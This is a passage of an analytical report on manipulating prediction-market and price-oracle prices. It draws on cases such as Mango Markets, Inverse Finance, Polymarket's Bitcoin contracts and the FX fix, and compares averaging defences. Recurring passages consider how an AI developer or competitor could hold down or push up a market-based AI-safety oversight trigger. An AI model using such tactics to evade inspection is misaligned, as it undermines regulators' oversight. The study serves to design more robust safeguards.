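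Correction seemed faster with the redeemable currency, but this may be because those markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, other traders undid 43% of the push in the redeemable currency and 51% in mana. The sample was too small to say more, and Manifold closed the new markets in February 2025, before all of them had a full week of prices. The follow-up still weakens the objection that people failed to correct prices only because they couldn't cash out.

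A more serious limit on the main experiment is that its markets were small. To save money, Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2) to move by five points. The average market in their sample had 27 traders. Automated programs make a large share of the trades on Manifold, but they may not trade in markets this small. The result applies best to small markets with few well-informed traders, and nobody has run a comparable test on a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

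Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and would look more like informed trading. But large markets also attract more traders, and in their data, prices corrected faster in markets with more traders. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger without an experiment. They also think their results understate the danger, since they traded only once in each market and a real manipulator could keep trading.

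### How much of the money a manipulator would need

Smart and colleagues used a simulation to study traders who are too large to test on real exchanges. In each round, 100 traders receive a noisy but unbiased signal of an event's true probability. They combine it with what they believed before, decide how much to bet, and the price moves with the balance of buying and selling. One very large trader, or "whale", has a fixed opinion that is wrong. Once the price settles,

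price error = ρ · (W − η)

where ρ is the whale's share of all the money in the market, W is what the whale thinks a contract is worth, and η is its true value. If the whale has 40% of the money and values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents, the price settles at 54 cents. To have that share, the whale needs about 67 times as much money as the average trader.

Smart and colleagues conclude that in their set-up a whale needs about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Their formula implies that the market is less safe than this suggests, because it has no threshold and the 40% applies to a whale whose opinion is off by only ten cents, which moves the price by four cents. A manipulator who buys as if the contract were certain to pay $1 would need only 8% of the money to raise the price by the same amount.

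How quickly an error fades depends on how the other traders learn. Let h be the weight a trader gives to the market price, which measures herding, and s the share of the remaining weight that goes to the trader's old opinion. Averaged over traders according to their money, the error will generally fade if

h + (1 − h) · s < 1

The remaining weight, (1 − h)(1 − s), goes to fresh evidence. The condition therefore requires at least one trader with money to give some weight to new facts about the event. In the simulations, mild or moderate herding barely slowed the recovery from a whale with 30% of the money. When everyone copied the price completely, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Stubborn traders, who hold on to their old opinions, also made errors last longer.

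The simulation's results depend mainly on the generous assumption that all the ordinary traders keep receiving unbiased, though noisy, evidence about the truth. When Smart and colleagues gave all the traders the same bias instead, the price became inaccurate even without a whale. The 40% figure also depends on their choice of parameters, so it shouldn't be applied to Polymarket or any other exchange.

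One result supports Hanson. Well-informed traders made more money when a whale was present, and that extra profit is supposed to attract them. But the simulation has a fixed number of traders, so it can't show whether the profits would bring in new ones, or how soon.

### Two large election bettors

On the morning of 23 October 2012, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney contracts on Intrade, then a leading prediction market. The price rose from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, which made the presidential election look almost tied. Other traders soon pushed it back down, in a busy market with plenty of polls to compare the price with. An oversight trigger set to fire on a single reading above 45 cents would still have gone off.

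Nobody has confirmed who placed the order or why. It looks like manipulation because a buyer seeking a profit would normally try not to drive up their own purchase price. But an impatient buyer with a strong opinion might have placed the same order.

The second case shows how misleading that kind of inference can be. In the weeks before the 2024 election, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds, which were well above what the polls suggested. The Wall Street Journal reported suspicions of an influence campaign. The trader turned out to have paid for private polls and seems to have wanted to make money. Orders on an exchange look the same whether the trader has private polls or only wants news coverage.

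Trump's victory doesn't prove that the trader's estimate was better than the market's, since a candidate with a 50% chance wins half the time. A loss wouldn't have proved manipulation either. To distinguish an informed bet from manipulation, an investigator would need to know what the trader knew and what else they stood to gain, and the trading record contains neither. A regulator whose trigger had just fired would have to decide whether to trust the price long before anyone knew if it had been manipulated.

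A smaller bet can move the price further in a market with less money. Early in 2026, a Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 on contracts for Matt Mahan, a candidate for governor of California. The price implied a 96% chance of victory, although Mahan was polling at about 4%. Other traders bought the opposite side and the price gradually fell, but too slowly for people who had already acted on it. By then the New York Post and others had reported strong support for Mahan, according to an August 2026 article in bangkokbiznews, a Thai business newspaper.

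### What a hundred dollars can move

In August 2026, reports spread that a few hundred dollars could change the odds in many election markets. The most detailed source is Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing on 7,466 markets about that year's US congressional races, with data up to 10 August. It found that 87% of the markets had less than $10,000 in total trading. In 69% of those with current order books, $100 would have moved the price by at least five cents.

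In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, the 87% also includes markets with more trading but very few traders. The two versions can't both be right, but most of the markets were thin under either one.

The claim that a few hundred dollars could move the odds by ten points appears to come from a separate calculation. CNN had cited a Kalshi market on the next speaker of the House of Representatives, in which people had traded only $16,000. As evidence for the claim, bangkokbiznews, which draws partly on Bloomberg News reporting, cites the order books of markets of similar size.

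Both figures describe the immediate effect of an order on the offers available at the time. They don't show how long the new price would last. The Manifold experiment helps answer that question, although it took place on another site. The data also come from three months before the election, and in the 2024 cycle more than 90% of the betting came after that point. Many of these markets will be deeper by November.

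Popular markets are much more expensive to move. In December 2025, moving JD Vance's price in Kalshi's market on the 2028 presidential election from 30 cents to 33 would have taken a little over $30,000. That is about $10,000 a cent, compared with $20 a cent or less in most of the small congressional markets. An exchange's overall size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to move a particular price on it.

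### Why volume is a poor guide to depth

A market's depth depends on the offers available now, but journalists often judge a market by its trading volume, the total value of past trades. If two accounts sell the same 1,000 contracts back and forth 100 times at 50 cents each, they produce $50,000 of volume and add nothing to depth. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that this practice, called wash trading, made up an average of 25% of all buying and selling on Polymarket over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

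A regulator can't correct for fake volume by subtracting a quarter from every market's total, because the fake share varied over time and a manipulator who wanted a market to look trustworthy could add to it. Even genuine volume isn't directly comparable between exchanges. Polymarket counts both sides of each trade and Kalshi counts one, so the Anti-Corruption Data Collective had to recalculate the totals before comparing them.

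Volume may also come from very few people. In Polymarket's congressional markets, the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of volume, and ten wallets for 17%. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. If a few large traders do most of the correcting in a market, its price is vulnerable when they are busy elsewhere or when one of them is the manipulator.

The Manifold data show a similar pattern. How much of a push other traders undid was significantly related to trading in the previous 24 hours, but not to total volume. A regulator would learn more from whether people are trading now, and how large a trade it would take to move the price, than from total volume since the market opened.

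### Rare and distant questions about AI

Many of the Manifold markets concerned AI, so the evidence is fairly close to the questions a safety regulator would ask. But Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would resolve after 2025, partly because very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate. The questions that matter most for AI safety, such as whether a system will cause a mass-casualty accident within five years, are mostly long-run questions like the ones they excluded.

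Traders need evidence besides the price to recognize that it is wrong. In an election market they have polls, but for a rare accident there may be no earlier cases to count, and months may pass without relevant news. Many traders will then treat the price itself as their best evidence. A forecast from a site such as Metaculus might help if the forecasters there aren't looking at the same price. A market is most useful to a regulator when no other estimate exists, which is also when correction is likely to be weakest.

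The pay for correcting such a price is also poor. If a developer pushes down the price of an accident contract to prevent an alarm, anyone who buys it can expect a good return on average but will usually lose the whole stake. In Smart and colleagues' model, a trader with one common attitude to risk will spend this share of their money:

(estimate − price) / (1 − price)

A trader who thinks the chance of an accident is 5%, and sees a price of two cents, would invest about 3% of their money. With $10,000 to invest, that is roughly $300, even though the trader believes the contract is worth two and a half times its price.

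Correcting a false alarm is safer, but it may earn traders less than a safe asset would. Suppose a five-year version of the accident contract triggers an inspection above 20 cents, and the exchange pays no interest. Everyone thinks the chance of an accident is 5%, but a competitor has pushed the price to 21 cents. Someone who bets against the accident pays 79 cents now and can expect 95 cents on average in five years. The same 79 cents in a safe asset at 4% would grow to 96 cents, so a trader who planned to hold the bet to the end would have no financial reason to correct the price.

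## What happened when manipulated prices controlled money

Little of value depended on the Manifold prices that researchers moved. Crypto platforms can use a price to issue a loan, close a trader's position or settle a bet within seconds, without anyone approving the payment. People have repeatedly moved such prices to make money, and in each of the best-documented cases they got past a different kind of protection.

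### Mango Markets: a correct price for collateral nobody could sell

Mango Markets was a crypto exchange run by programs on the Solana blockchain. Customers could borrow against everything in their accounts, including unrealized profits on futures. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, who held a large futures position in Mango's own token, MNGO, bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold. Mango's programs valued the position at the higher price and let Eisenberg borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other assets (many accounts say $116 million). The price of MNGO then collapsed, and the platform could no longer repay its depositors.

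The oracle accurately reported the price at which MNGO was trading, so a more accurate feed wouldn't have helped. The mistake was to assume that a holding is worth its price times its quantity, which is true only if the owner can sell without moving the price. The market was so thin that one buyer could raise the price tenfold, so nobody could have sold $110 million of MNGO near the top.

Eisenberg said publicly that the trades were legal and made a deal with the holders of Mango's token. They voted to let him keep part of the money if he returned about $67 million. They also promised not to press charges, but their promise didn't bind the US government.

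### Why the convictions did not stand

At Eisenberg's trial in April 2024, his lawyers called the trades a "successful, legal trading strategy" that Mango had allowed, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Prosecutors argued that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

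On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on the vacated charges.

The commodities convictions failed because the government tried the case in New York, while Eisenberg had made all the trades from Puerto Rico, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors offered. A contractor for AscendEX, one of the exchanges Eisenberg had used, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price. The judge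 held that neither was an essential part of the crime. On the wire fraud charge, prosecutors had also failed to prove a material false statement, which is hard to do when the lender is a program.

The ruling did not make this kind of trading legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the argument about what Mango's software allowed did not cover trades on other exchanges. The court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

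Fines and prison sentences help deter manipulation, but the Mango case suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on them too much. Eisenberg openly admitted to the trades, yet two and a half years later none of his convictions for them still stood. An anonymous manipulator, or one in a country that doesn't cooperate, would face less risk of punishment.

### Inverse Finance: an average that failed

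Averaging prices over time is the usual protection against brief manipulation, and the lending service Inverse Finance used it. It valued INV, its own token, by a time-weighted average price (TWAP) from a pool on the exchange SushiSwap. On 2 April 2022 that price reached $20,926, and someone borrowed $15.6 million against INV at the inflated value.

*INV Price Manipulation Incident* (Patb, 2022), the company's account of the attack, attributes it to a bug in the size of the averaging window. A price that lasts 15 seconds has a weight of less than 1% in a correct 30-minute average, but if a bug shrinks the window to those 15 seconds, the average equals the manipulated price.

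Countertrading also failed to correct the price. The pool was thin compared with the market for INV on Coinbase, a large exchange, so anyone who noticed the price gap could have bought INV on Coinbase and sold it into the pool at a large profit. Patb says nobody did, partly because the attacker had found a way to keep other traders out.

The attacker started with about $3 million, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender Inverse Finance Exploited for $15.6M* (2022), which called the attack "notably well-financed". The loans brought in five times as much, so the attacker would have made a profit even after losing all of the starting money. CertiK's *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022) gives the loss as about $14.5 million but lists the same borrowed tokens, so its total seems to differ from CoinDesk's $15.6 million only because it values the tokens differently.

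Published estimates of the cost of moving an average price assume that the program calculates the average correctly. At Inverse, the relevant cost was that of exploiting the bug, which a formula based on the pool's reserves wouldn't have revealed.

Inverse paused borrowing and promised to repay the affected depositors in full without using INV. It expected repayment to take weeks or a few months. A second attack before the end of the summer took about $1.2 million more, by CertiK's estimate.

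### Hyperliquid: operators who chose a different price

Hyperliquid is a crypto futures exchange. When a trader's losses use up their collateral, a shared vault can take over the position, and customers with money in the vault bear any further loss. In March 2025 a trader built up a bet of several million dollars against JELLY, a token with a small market. Its price then rose more than fourfold in about an hour. The vault took over the losing bet, and its paper loss reached roughly $12 million.

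The design relied on the vault being able to close any position it took over at near the current price. But JELLY's market was so thin that trying to close the bet would have pushed the price up further.

Hyperliquid's validators, the small group of operators who run its blockchain, voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. They settled all positions at $0.0095, although the market price had peaked at about $0.05. That price turned the vault's loss into a gain of about $700,000. Hyperliquid promised to compensate other customers who had held JELLY, except accounts it had flagged as suspicious.

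The override probably stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. It also cancelled the gains of anyone who had honestly bet that JELLY would rise, at least until the exchange compensated them. The people who chose the new price had a stake in the result. If officials could override an AI trigger in the same way, a manipulator who failed to move the price could try to influence the officials instead.

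### Bitcoin bets and the last ten seconds

Mango, Inverse and Hyperliquid were single events, reconstructed afterwards. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract offers better evidence because a new one starts 288 times a day and every trade on Polymarket is public. Dai and colleagues studied the 16,073 contracts traded between the launch on 12 February 2026 and 8 April. They compared Bitcoin trading on Binance in those eight weeks with trading on 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contract.

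A small push to Bitcoin's price in the last few seconds could be enough to change which side wins, because the price typically ended the five minutes only 0.066% from where it started. Still, the bets look small compared with the market that someone would have to move. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each paying at most $1, and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

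After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds was 50% larger, relative to the rest of the five minutes, than in 2025. Price moves in those seconds were 15% larger. About a tenth of the average move reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened in 2025. If traders had been acting on real news, the price should have stayed where they moved it.

Trading at the close might have changed for some other reason, so a comparison between contracts is more convincing. In about 6% of contracts, the market odds for each side were still between 40% and 60% ten seconds before the close. A small price change is most likely to decide the bet in these contracts. The late jump in Binance trading was 3.9 times as large in them as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

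Just before those close finishes, depth on Binance was about 19% higher than the usual pattern would predict, while depth on Polymarket was 64% lower. Dai and colleagues explain that firms posting offers on Binance lose money to better-informed traders, and someone who is only trying to win a bet has no special information about Bitcoin. On Polymarket, the same person is about to win at the firms' expense, so the firms withdraw their offers. A regulator who checked only the depth of the Bitcoin market would have thought the price was becoming safer from manipulation.

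### How often the pushes changed the winner

To find the contracts most likely to involve manipulation, Dai and colleagues gave each one a score:

push score = net trading in the last 10 seconds / typical net trading in 10 seconds earlier on

Net trading here means the absolute difference between buying and selling on Binance. The top tenth of contracts, 1,613 in all, were labelled as manipulated. Each scored above 16, while a typical normal contract scored 0.9. The one-tenth cutoff is a convention, so it isn't an estimate of how common manipulation was. Some of the late bursts were probably ordinary large trades, and some contracts labelled normal may have involved smaller manipulations.

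The average burst was $1.7 million in manipulated contracts and $68,000 in normal ones. About 44% of the manipulated contracts fell on a weekend, compared with 27% of normal ones, and they were also more common at night, when moving the price takes less money. They were quieter than normal before the final burst, but this is partly a result of how the score works, since a quiet contract needs a smaller burst to reach 16.

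The table shows how often the less likely side won when the burst was in its favour.

| Market's estimate for the favourite, 10 seconds before the close | Underdog's wins after a push in its favour | Underdog's wins in normal contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

In the last row, 304 bursts went against a side priced as almost certain to win, and about 104 of them succeeded. At the normal rate, only three would have succeeded.

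These figures show that large late trades could decide a bet, but not why people made them. Hedging, the main innocent explanation, doesn't fit well. A firm that has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to protect itself against a rise, but when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so the firm has little to protect. In contracts with an upward push, the market makers together were short by about 1,350 contracts as the last ten seconds began. They stood to lose about $1,400 at most, far too little to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin as a hedge.

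### What the $8.2 million measures

Dai and colleagues could see how much each wallet won or lost on Polymarket. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test. They gained $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated contracts, and market makers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

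The $8.2 million is an estimate of how much likely manipulators gained. They were identified by whether they made money, so the estimate will include some people who were lucky or well informed. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the total ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million. The estimate also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on Binance, where outsiders can't see who made each trade. The 821 wallets together gained an average of $5,096 per manipulated contract. If they were behind the bursts, losing 0.3% on $1.7 million of Bitcoin trades would have cancelled that gain.

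Breaking even on normal contracts is weak evidence of manipulation, because people who were just lucky on the manipulated ones would probably do no better than average on the others. Comparing results over time is more useful. In the 79 days to 6 August 2026, the same test picked out 921 wallets, with gains of $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. Polymarket then began settling contracts on an average price, and the bursts in the last ten seconds largely stopped. Dai and colleagues applied the test again to the 79 days after the change, this time using the contracts with the largest bursts over the whole last minute, and found only 184 wallets, with gains of $1.1 million. People were also betting less by then, but luck and ordinary skill probably account for only a small part of the earlier gains.

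Press reports also gave a lower figure, $1.28 million. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, describes it as ordinary traders' net loss. Singapore Management University, where one of the researchers works, gives the same figure. Neither explains how it was calculated. The paper's estimate of what ordinary traders lost on manipulated contracts is $7.6 million, about six times as much.

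### The fifteen-minute contract

Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute version of the contract in October 2025, using the same oracle. In the four months before the five-minute contract arrived, settlements of the fifteen-minute contract increased late trading on Binance by only 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and caused no detectable reversal afterwards. The fifteen-minute contract was then the most heavily traded of its type, so a lack of money at stake can't explain the difference. Dai and colleagues think the reason is that Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer contracts are close enough at the end for a push to change the outcome.

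Their later data suggest that the fifteen-minute contract made manipulation rarer but did not eliminate it. By spring 2026, both contracts settled at the same moment every fifteen minutes. When only the fifteen-minute contract's outcome was still close, the late burst of trading on Binance was about three times as large as when neither was close, and more of the price move reversed.

In the 11 cases where both contracts were close, the burst was about 48 times as large as when a five-minute contract settled alone and its result was no longer in doubt. That is a very small sample, but it makes sense that a push becomes more attractive when it can win two bets at once.

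### Why informed traders didn't fix the price

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea's argument that manipulators make prices more accurate assumes that traders are eventually paid according to the truth. On Polymarket, someone who correctly judged that Bitcoin was heading down could still lose if manipulators held its price up for the last few seconds of the bet. Because the manipulators were changing the outcome itself, good information about Bitcoin's value was not enough to profit by betting against them.

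Dai and colleagues describe this with a model in which a manipulator first buys the contract and then trades Bitcoin just before settlement. On average,

ordinary bettors' losses = manipulator's profit + cost of the push + market maker's extra margin

The bettors' losses therefore cover both the cost of moving the price and the manipulator's profit. The Bitcoin price in the model also becomes less informative, because nobody can tell the manipulator's purchase from an informed one.

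This last result depends partly on how the model is set up. The manipulator's order replaces one that an informed trader might have made, and the chance that an informed trader turns up is fixed, so the model omits the effect Hanson describes, in which a manipulator's losses attract more informed traders. This omission may be serious over months, but it matters much less in a ten-second burst, when nobody has time to do research or raise money.

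### Attacks on the judgement of what happened

Contracts on politics and war have no oracle that can read the answer from an exchange. Polymarket sends disputed results to a vote among holders of UMA's token. In March 2025 such a vote decided a contract, with about $7 million of trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The token holders voted that the two governments had already agreed, although they did not sign a deal until 30 April. One holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because it didn't regard this as a market failure.

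Critics accused the large holder of voting to win bets. The votes alone don't prove that, and some people may honestly have thought that the governments had agreed in substance. The large holder had only a quarter of the votes, so other holders must have voted the same way. UMA penalises holders who vote with the losing side, which gives small holders a reason to follow a large one regardless of what they believe. A manipulator might therefore need far less than 51% of the voting tokens, the share UMA uses to estimate the cost of an attack.

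In March 2026, bettors tried to change the evidence about the outcome of their bet. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March, and missiles that Israel intercepted did not count. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh that day. People who stood to lose money asked Fabian to change the report to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed. When Fabian refused, some of them sent death threats. Fabian went to the police and described the threats in the newspaper.

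Sending a threat costs almost nothing, and a deeper market doesn't protect against it. If anything, depth makes the problem worse, because people can bet more money on the same news report. A contract on whether an AI developer had a serious safety incident could put similar pressure on the engineers, auditors or journalists whose accounts would settle it.

### The gain lay outside the market that moved

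In the crypto cases, the manipulators could afford to lose money in the market they moved because they expected to gain more elsewhere. Eisenberg overpaid for MNGO but took out loans worth far more than the purchases cost. The Bitcoin traders had reason to accept small losses on Binance to win bets on Polymarket. In the disputes over Ukraine and the missile, the gain also came from bets, but the target of the pressure was a vote or a reporter rather than a market price.

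Traders may also set off a trigger by accident while trying to profit elsewhere. Those who pushed Bitcoin's price up or down were trying to win five-minute bets. If a lending program had been using the same price then, it might have liquidated somebody's loan. Similar bets are appearing on traditional assets. Cboe, a large US exchange company, began listing all-or-nothing options on the S&P 500 in June 2026, and Kalshi added fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August. The way these contracts settle may be harder to manipulate, but each gives someone another reason to move a price that other rules may use.

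The manipulation in these cases was brief. People needed the wrong price only until a program released a loan or settled a bet, and they could keep the money when the price recovered. For an oversight trigger, the equivalent would be a false alarm. A developer trying to avoid an inspection might have to hold a price down for months, which nobody did in these cases. Doing so may be too expensive, or no system may have rewarded it yet.

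### Feeds that held make no news

Thousands of lending markets and contracts use price feeds, but post-mortems cover only the ones that failed. A list of famous attacks therefore can't show how often such systems fail.

Dai and colleagues largely avoid this problem by starting from every contract in the period rather than from known attacks. But they chose a contract that was unusually easy to manipulate, because it lasted a very short time and settled on the price at a single moment. Their results show how people behaved when they could exploit a weakness every five minutes, and shouldn't be applied to price feeds in general.

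Some attacks are also missing from the record. A failed attempt may look like an ordinary bad trade, and a successful one may go unnoticed if it takes only a little from each victim. The Bitcoin bursts cost ordinary traders an average of $4,715 per manipulated contract, but typically more than 1,500 wallets traded in each one, so most people would have lost only a few dollars at a time. Researchers could find the pattern because Polymarket publishes every trade. If it had kept trades private, they could still have seen the bursts on Binance, but not who gained from them.

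## Which defences have worked, and what they cost

Averaging a price over a longer window is the defence with the best evidence. The foreign exchange market adopted a longer window in 2015 and Polymarket began averaging in 2026, and in both cases the signs of manipulation faded. Few other defences have had a real test against people trying to move a price.

### How banks moved the 4 p.m. fix

Currencies trade around the clock, so they have no natural closing price. Investment funds need one every day to value their foreign holdings, and most use the 4 p.m. fix, an exchange rate calculated from trades around 4 p.m. in London. Until February 2015, the calculation covered one minute of trading.

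A fund that wants to buy euros at the fix tells its bank beforehand. The bank promises to supply them at the fix rate, whatever it is, and buys euros in the market. If the fix ends up above the average price the bank paid, the bank keeps the difference. Its traders therefore want a high fix, and their own buying can help push it up.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that between 2008 and 2013 traders at rival banks told each other about their clients' orders and tried to manipulate the exchange rate. It fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion in 2014. About $5.3 trillion of currency changed hands every day at the time, but the amount that mattered to the traders was how much they had to trade in one particular minute.

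The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments on financial regulation, recommended a wider window in *Final Report on Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014). It left the exact length to the company that runs the benchmark, which chose five minutes. According to Investment Executive, a trade newspaper, five minutes was also the median suggestion from market participants for major currencies, and they wanted longer windows for less-traded currencies.

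Evans, O'Neill and colleagues studied the widening of the fix's one-minute window in *Fixing the Fix?* (2018), using records that identified the firm behind each order on a major trading platform. When they added outlying trades to a simulated series of prices, the wider window halved the trades' effect on the fix. But that effect was already below 0.01% with the one-minute window, because the fix samples one trade a second from each platform and takes medians.

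Real prices provide better evidence. If traders push a rate up for the fix, it tends to fall back afterwards. Evans and colleagues found that these reversals shrank steadily from 2012 and were absent from 2015. Since they were already shrinking before the window changed, the investigations that became public in 2013 probably explain part of the decline. The FSB (2015) also credited both the reforms and closer scrutiny of the banks in its progress report.

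The wider window made it harder for funds to match the fix, the benchmark rate. For a fund trading throughout the window to match it, the typical error became two to five times as large in the largest currencies. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened during the fix, and market depth fell.

A longer window would probably add little. Benenchia, Galati and Lepone (2025), in *To fix or not to fix, the Fix*, compared windows of 5, 10 and 20 minutes using prices from 2015 to 2023. The longer windows brought limited gains in resistance to outliers, and the results differed between currencies. The benchmark's operator also set up a surveillance team as part of the 2015 reform, so nobody knows how well the five-minute window would have worked without one.

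### Two ways to use more time

Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts help separate the effect of a longer contract from the effect of settling on an averaged price. The fifteen-minute contract, which settled on a single price, had already shown a much smaller rise in late trading than the five-minute one.

The 60-second average adopted in August 2026 dilutes the push. Dai and colleagues found that when large late orders went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time in the eleven weeks before the change and 2.5% of the time afterwards, close to the normal 2%. The 921 wallets that had gained $7.4 million from manipulated contracts before the change made only $8,000 from them afterwards. Some of that drop was expected because the researchers had picked those wallets for their winnings, and only 323 were still trading, so the fall in the pushes' success rate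 is more convincing evidence.

Dai and colleagues also looked for manipulators who had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute, and found little sign of them. Distorting Bitcoin's price for a full minute is expensive because so many people trade it. A 60-second average would have made no difference on Manifold, where more than half of a five-point push remained after two months.

### What the delay costs

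A longer average takes longer to respond to real news. If a price jumps once and then stays at its new level, a simple average reaches the trigger after

delay = window × (trigger − old price) / (new price − old price)

The accident contract triggers an inspection when its price rises above 20 cents. If alarming news moves the price from 5 cents to 30, a three-day average takes 43 hours to reach 20 cents, and a 30-day average takes 18 days. Such delays may be acceptable for a danger that builds up over a year, but not if the developer plans to release the model the next day.

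The same average protects well against a brief false alarm, because the contract can never trade above $1. If the price started at 5 cents, someone would have to hold it near $1 for at least 16% of the three-day window, or more than 11 hours, and other traders would probably notice.

A regulator could delay a release for two days while officials investigate if the price stays above 20 cents for an hour, and start a full inspection if the three-day average is above 20 cents. A manipulator could still cause the two-day delay fairly cheaply, so this only makes sense if the delay does little harm.

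### Three ways to average five prices

It also matters how a program combines the readings, because the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median (the middle reading) can give quite different results. *How Uniswap V4's Truncated Oracle Addresses TWAP Vulnerabilities*, an article by the blockchain security firm Hacken, gives the example of a loan of $10,000 against 10 ether, which the lender liquidates if ether falls below $1,900. The true price is $2,200, but one of the last five readings is a false $500. The table adds two other cases.

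| Five readings | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,200 four times, $500 once | $1,860 | $1,636 | $2,200 |
| $2,200 four times, $9,680 once | $3,696 | $2,959 | $2,200 |
| $2,200 twice, $500 three times | $1,180 | $904 | $500 |

In the top row, using either mean would cause a sound loan to be liquidated. The geometric mean does worse, although Uniswap adopted it partly because it resists extreme prices. It reduces the effect of high prices, as the middle row shows, but exaggerates the effect of low ones. If the false reading were $1, the arithmetic mean would fall by only 20%, to about $1,760, while the geometric mean would fall to $472.

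A geometric mean therefore makes it harder to cause a false alarm in an oversight trigger, but easier to suppress a real one. If four readings of the accident contract are 5 cents and a competitor pushes the fifth to 95, the arithmetic mean is 23 cents, which sets off the inspection, while the geometric mean is only 9. But if four readings are 30 cents and the developer pushes the fifth down to 1, the arithmetic mean is still above 24 cents, while the geometric mean drops to about 15 and the inspection doesn't happen.

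A single bad reading, whether high or low, has little effect on the median. But the median fails abruptly when more than half the readings are false, as in the bottom row, so it gives little protection against someone who can hold the price at a false level for most of the window.

Whether a median responds to real news more slowly than a mean depends on where the trigger is. Earlier in the report, a 30-minute arithmetic mean took 20 minutes to liquidate a loan after its collateral suddenly lost 30% of its value. A median would have switched to the new price after 15. However, a median takes more computing work on a blockchain. *Ormer* (2024), which proposes a competing oracle, estimates that reading a median takes about 310,000 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computing work), compared with about 100,000 for a time-weighted average price. The difference would not matter to a regulator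 using an ordinary computer.

### Limiting how far each reading can move

Another approach is to limit how much the recorded price can change from one reading to the next. Uniswap's version 4 lets developers add a "truncated oracle" to a pool, which applies such a limit in every block before averaging. In Hacken's example, which uses a 5% limit, the pool's price is pushed from $2,200 to $500, but the recorded price falls only to $2,090. The false price must last two more blocks before the recorded price drops to $1,885 and the lender liquidates the loan.

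The code that Hacken reproduces has a limit of 9,116 ticks, which is much looser than 5%. Each tick is a price change of 0.01%, so the recorded price can rise or fall by a factor of about 2.5 in a single block. The false $500 would therefore be recorded as $884, and the geometric mean of the five readings would be about $1,833. That is better than $1,636 but still low enough to liquidate the loan. A limit this loose mainly stops the extremely large distortions that a manipulator needs to shift a 30-minute average with one or two false readings.

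A tighter limit delays the response to a real crash. If ether really fell from $2,200 to $500, a 5% limit would take 29 blocks to record the whole fall, or almost six minutes at Ethereum's usual pace. During that time, people could borrow against collateral that the lender still overvalued. A limit like this would also delay an oversight trigger's response to sudden bad news, because the size of a price change doesn't show whether the change is genuine.

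### More sources don't always mean more protection

The FSB also wanted the currency fix to draw on more trading platforms. Using several sources protects against a fault or a manipulator at one of them, but how much it helps depends on how the program weighs them. Müller and colleagues calculated the effect of weighting for pools that use the constant-product formula. Suppose three pools hold $8 million, $1 million and $1 million of dollar reserves, and nobody trades between them. A manipulator can move an equally weighted median by moving the prices in the two small pools. If the pools are weighted by their reserves, the manipulator has to move the price in the large one and loses four times as much.

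Müller and colleagues show that reserves are the best weights for a median, whatever the size of the distortion. A weighted mean costs slightly more to move by a small amount, because every pool contributes to it, but it can be much weaker against large distortions. When people can trade freely between the pools, their prices move together and the choice between a mean and a median hardly matters.

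That is roughly what happened with Polymarket's five-minute contract, because a price push on Binance soon spread to the other exchanges. Sources are only really independent if they don't copy each other, as with a market price, a forecasting tournament and a panel of auditors who haven't seen the price. Such sources are harder to find, and they may disagree for legitimate reasons.

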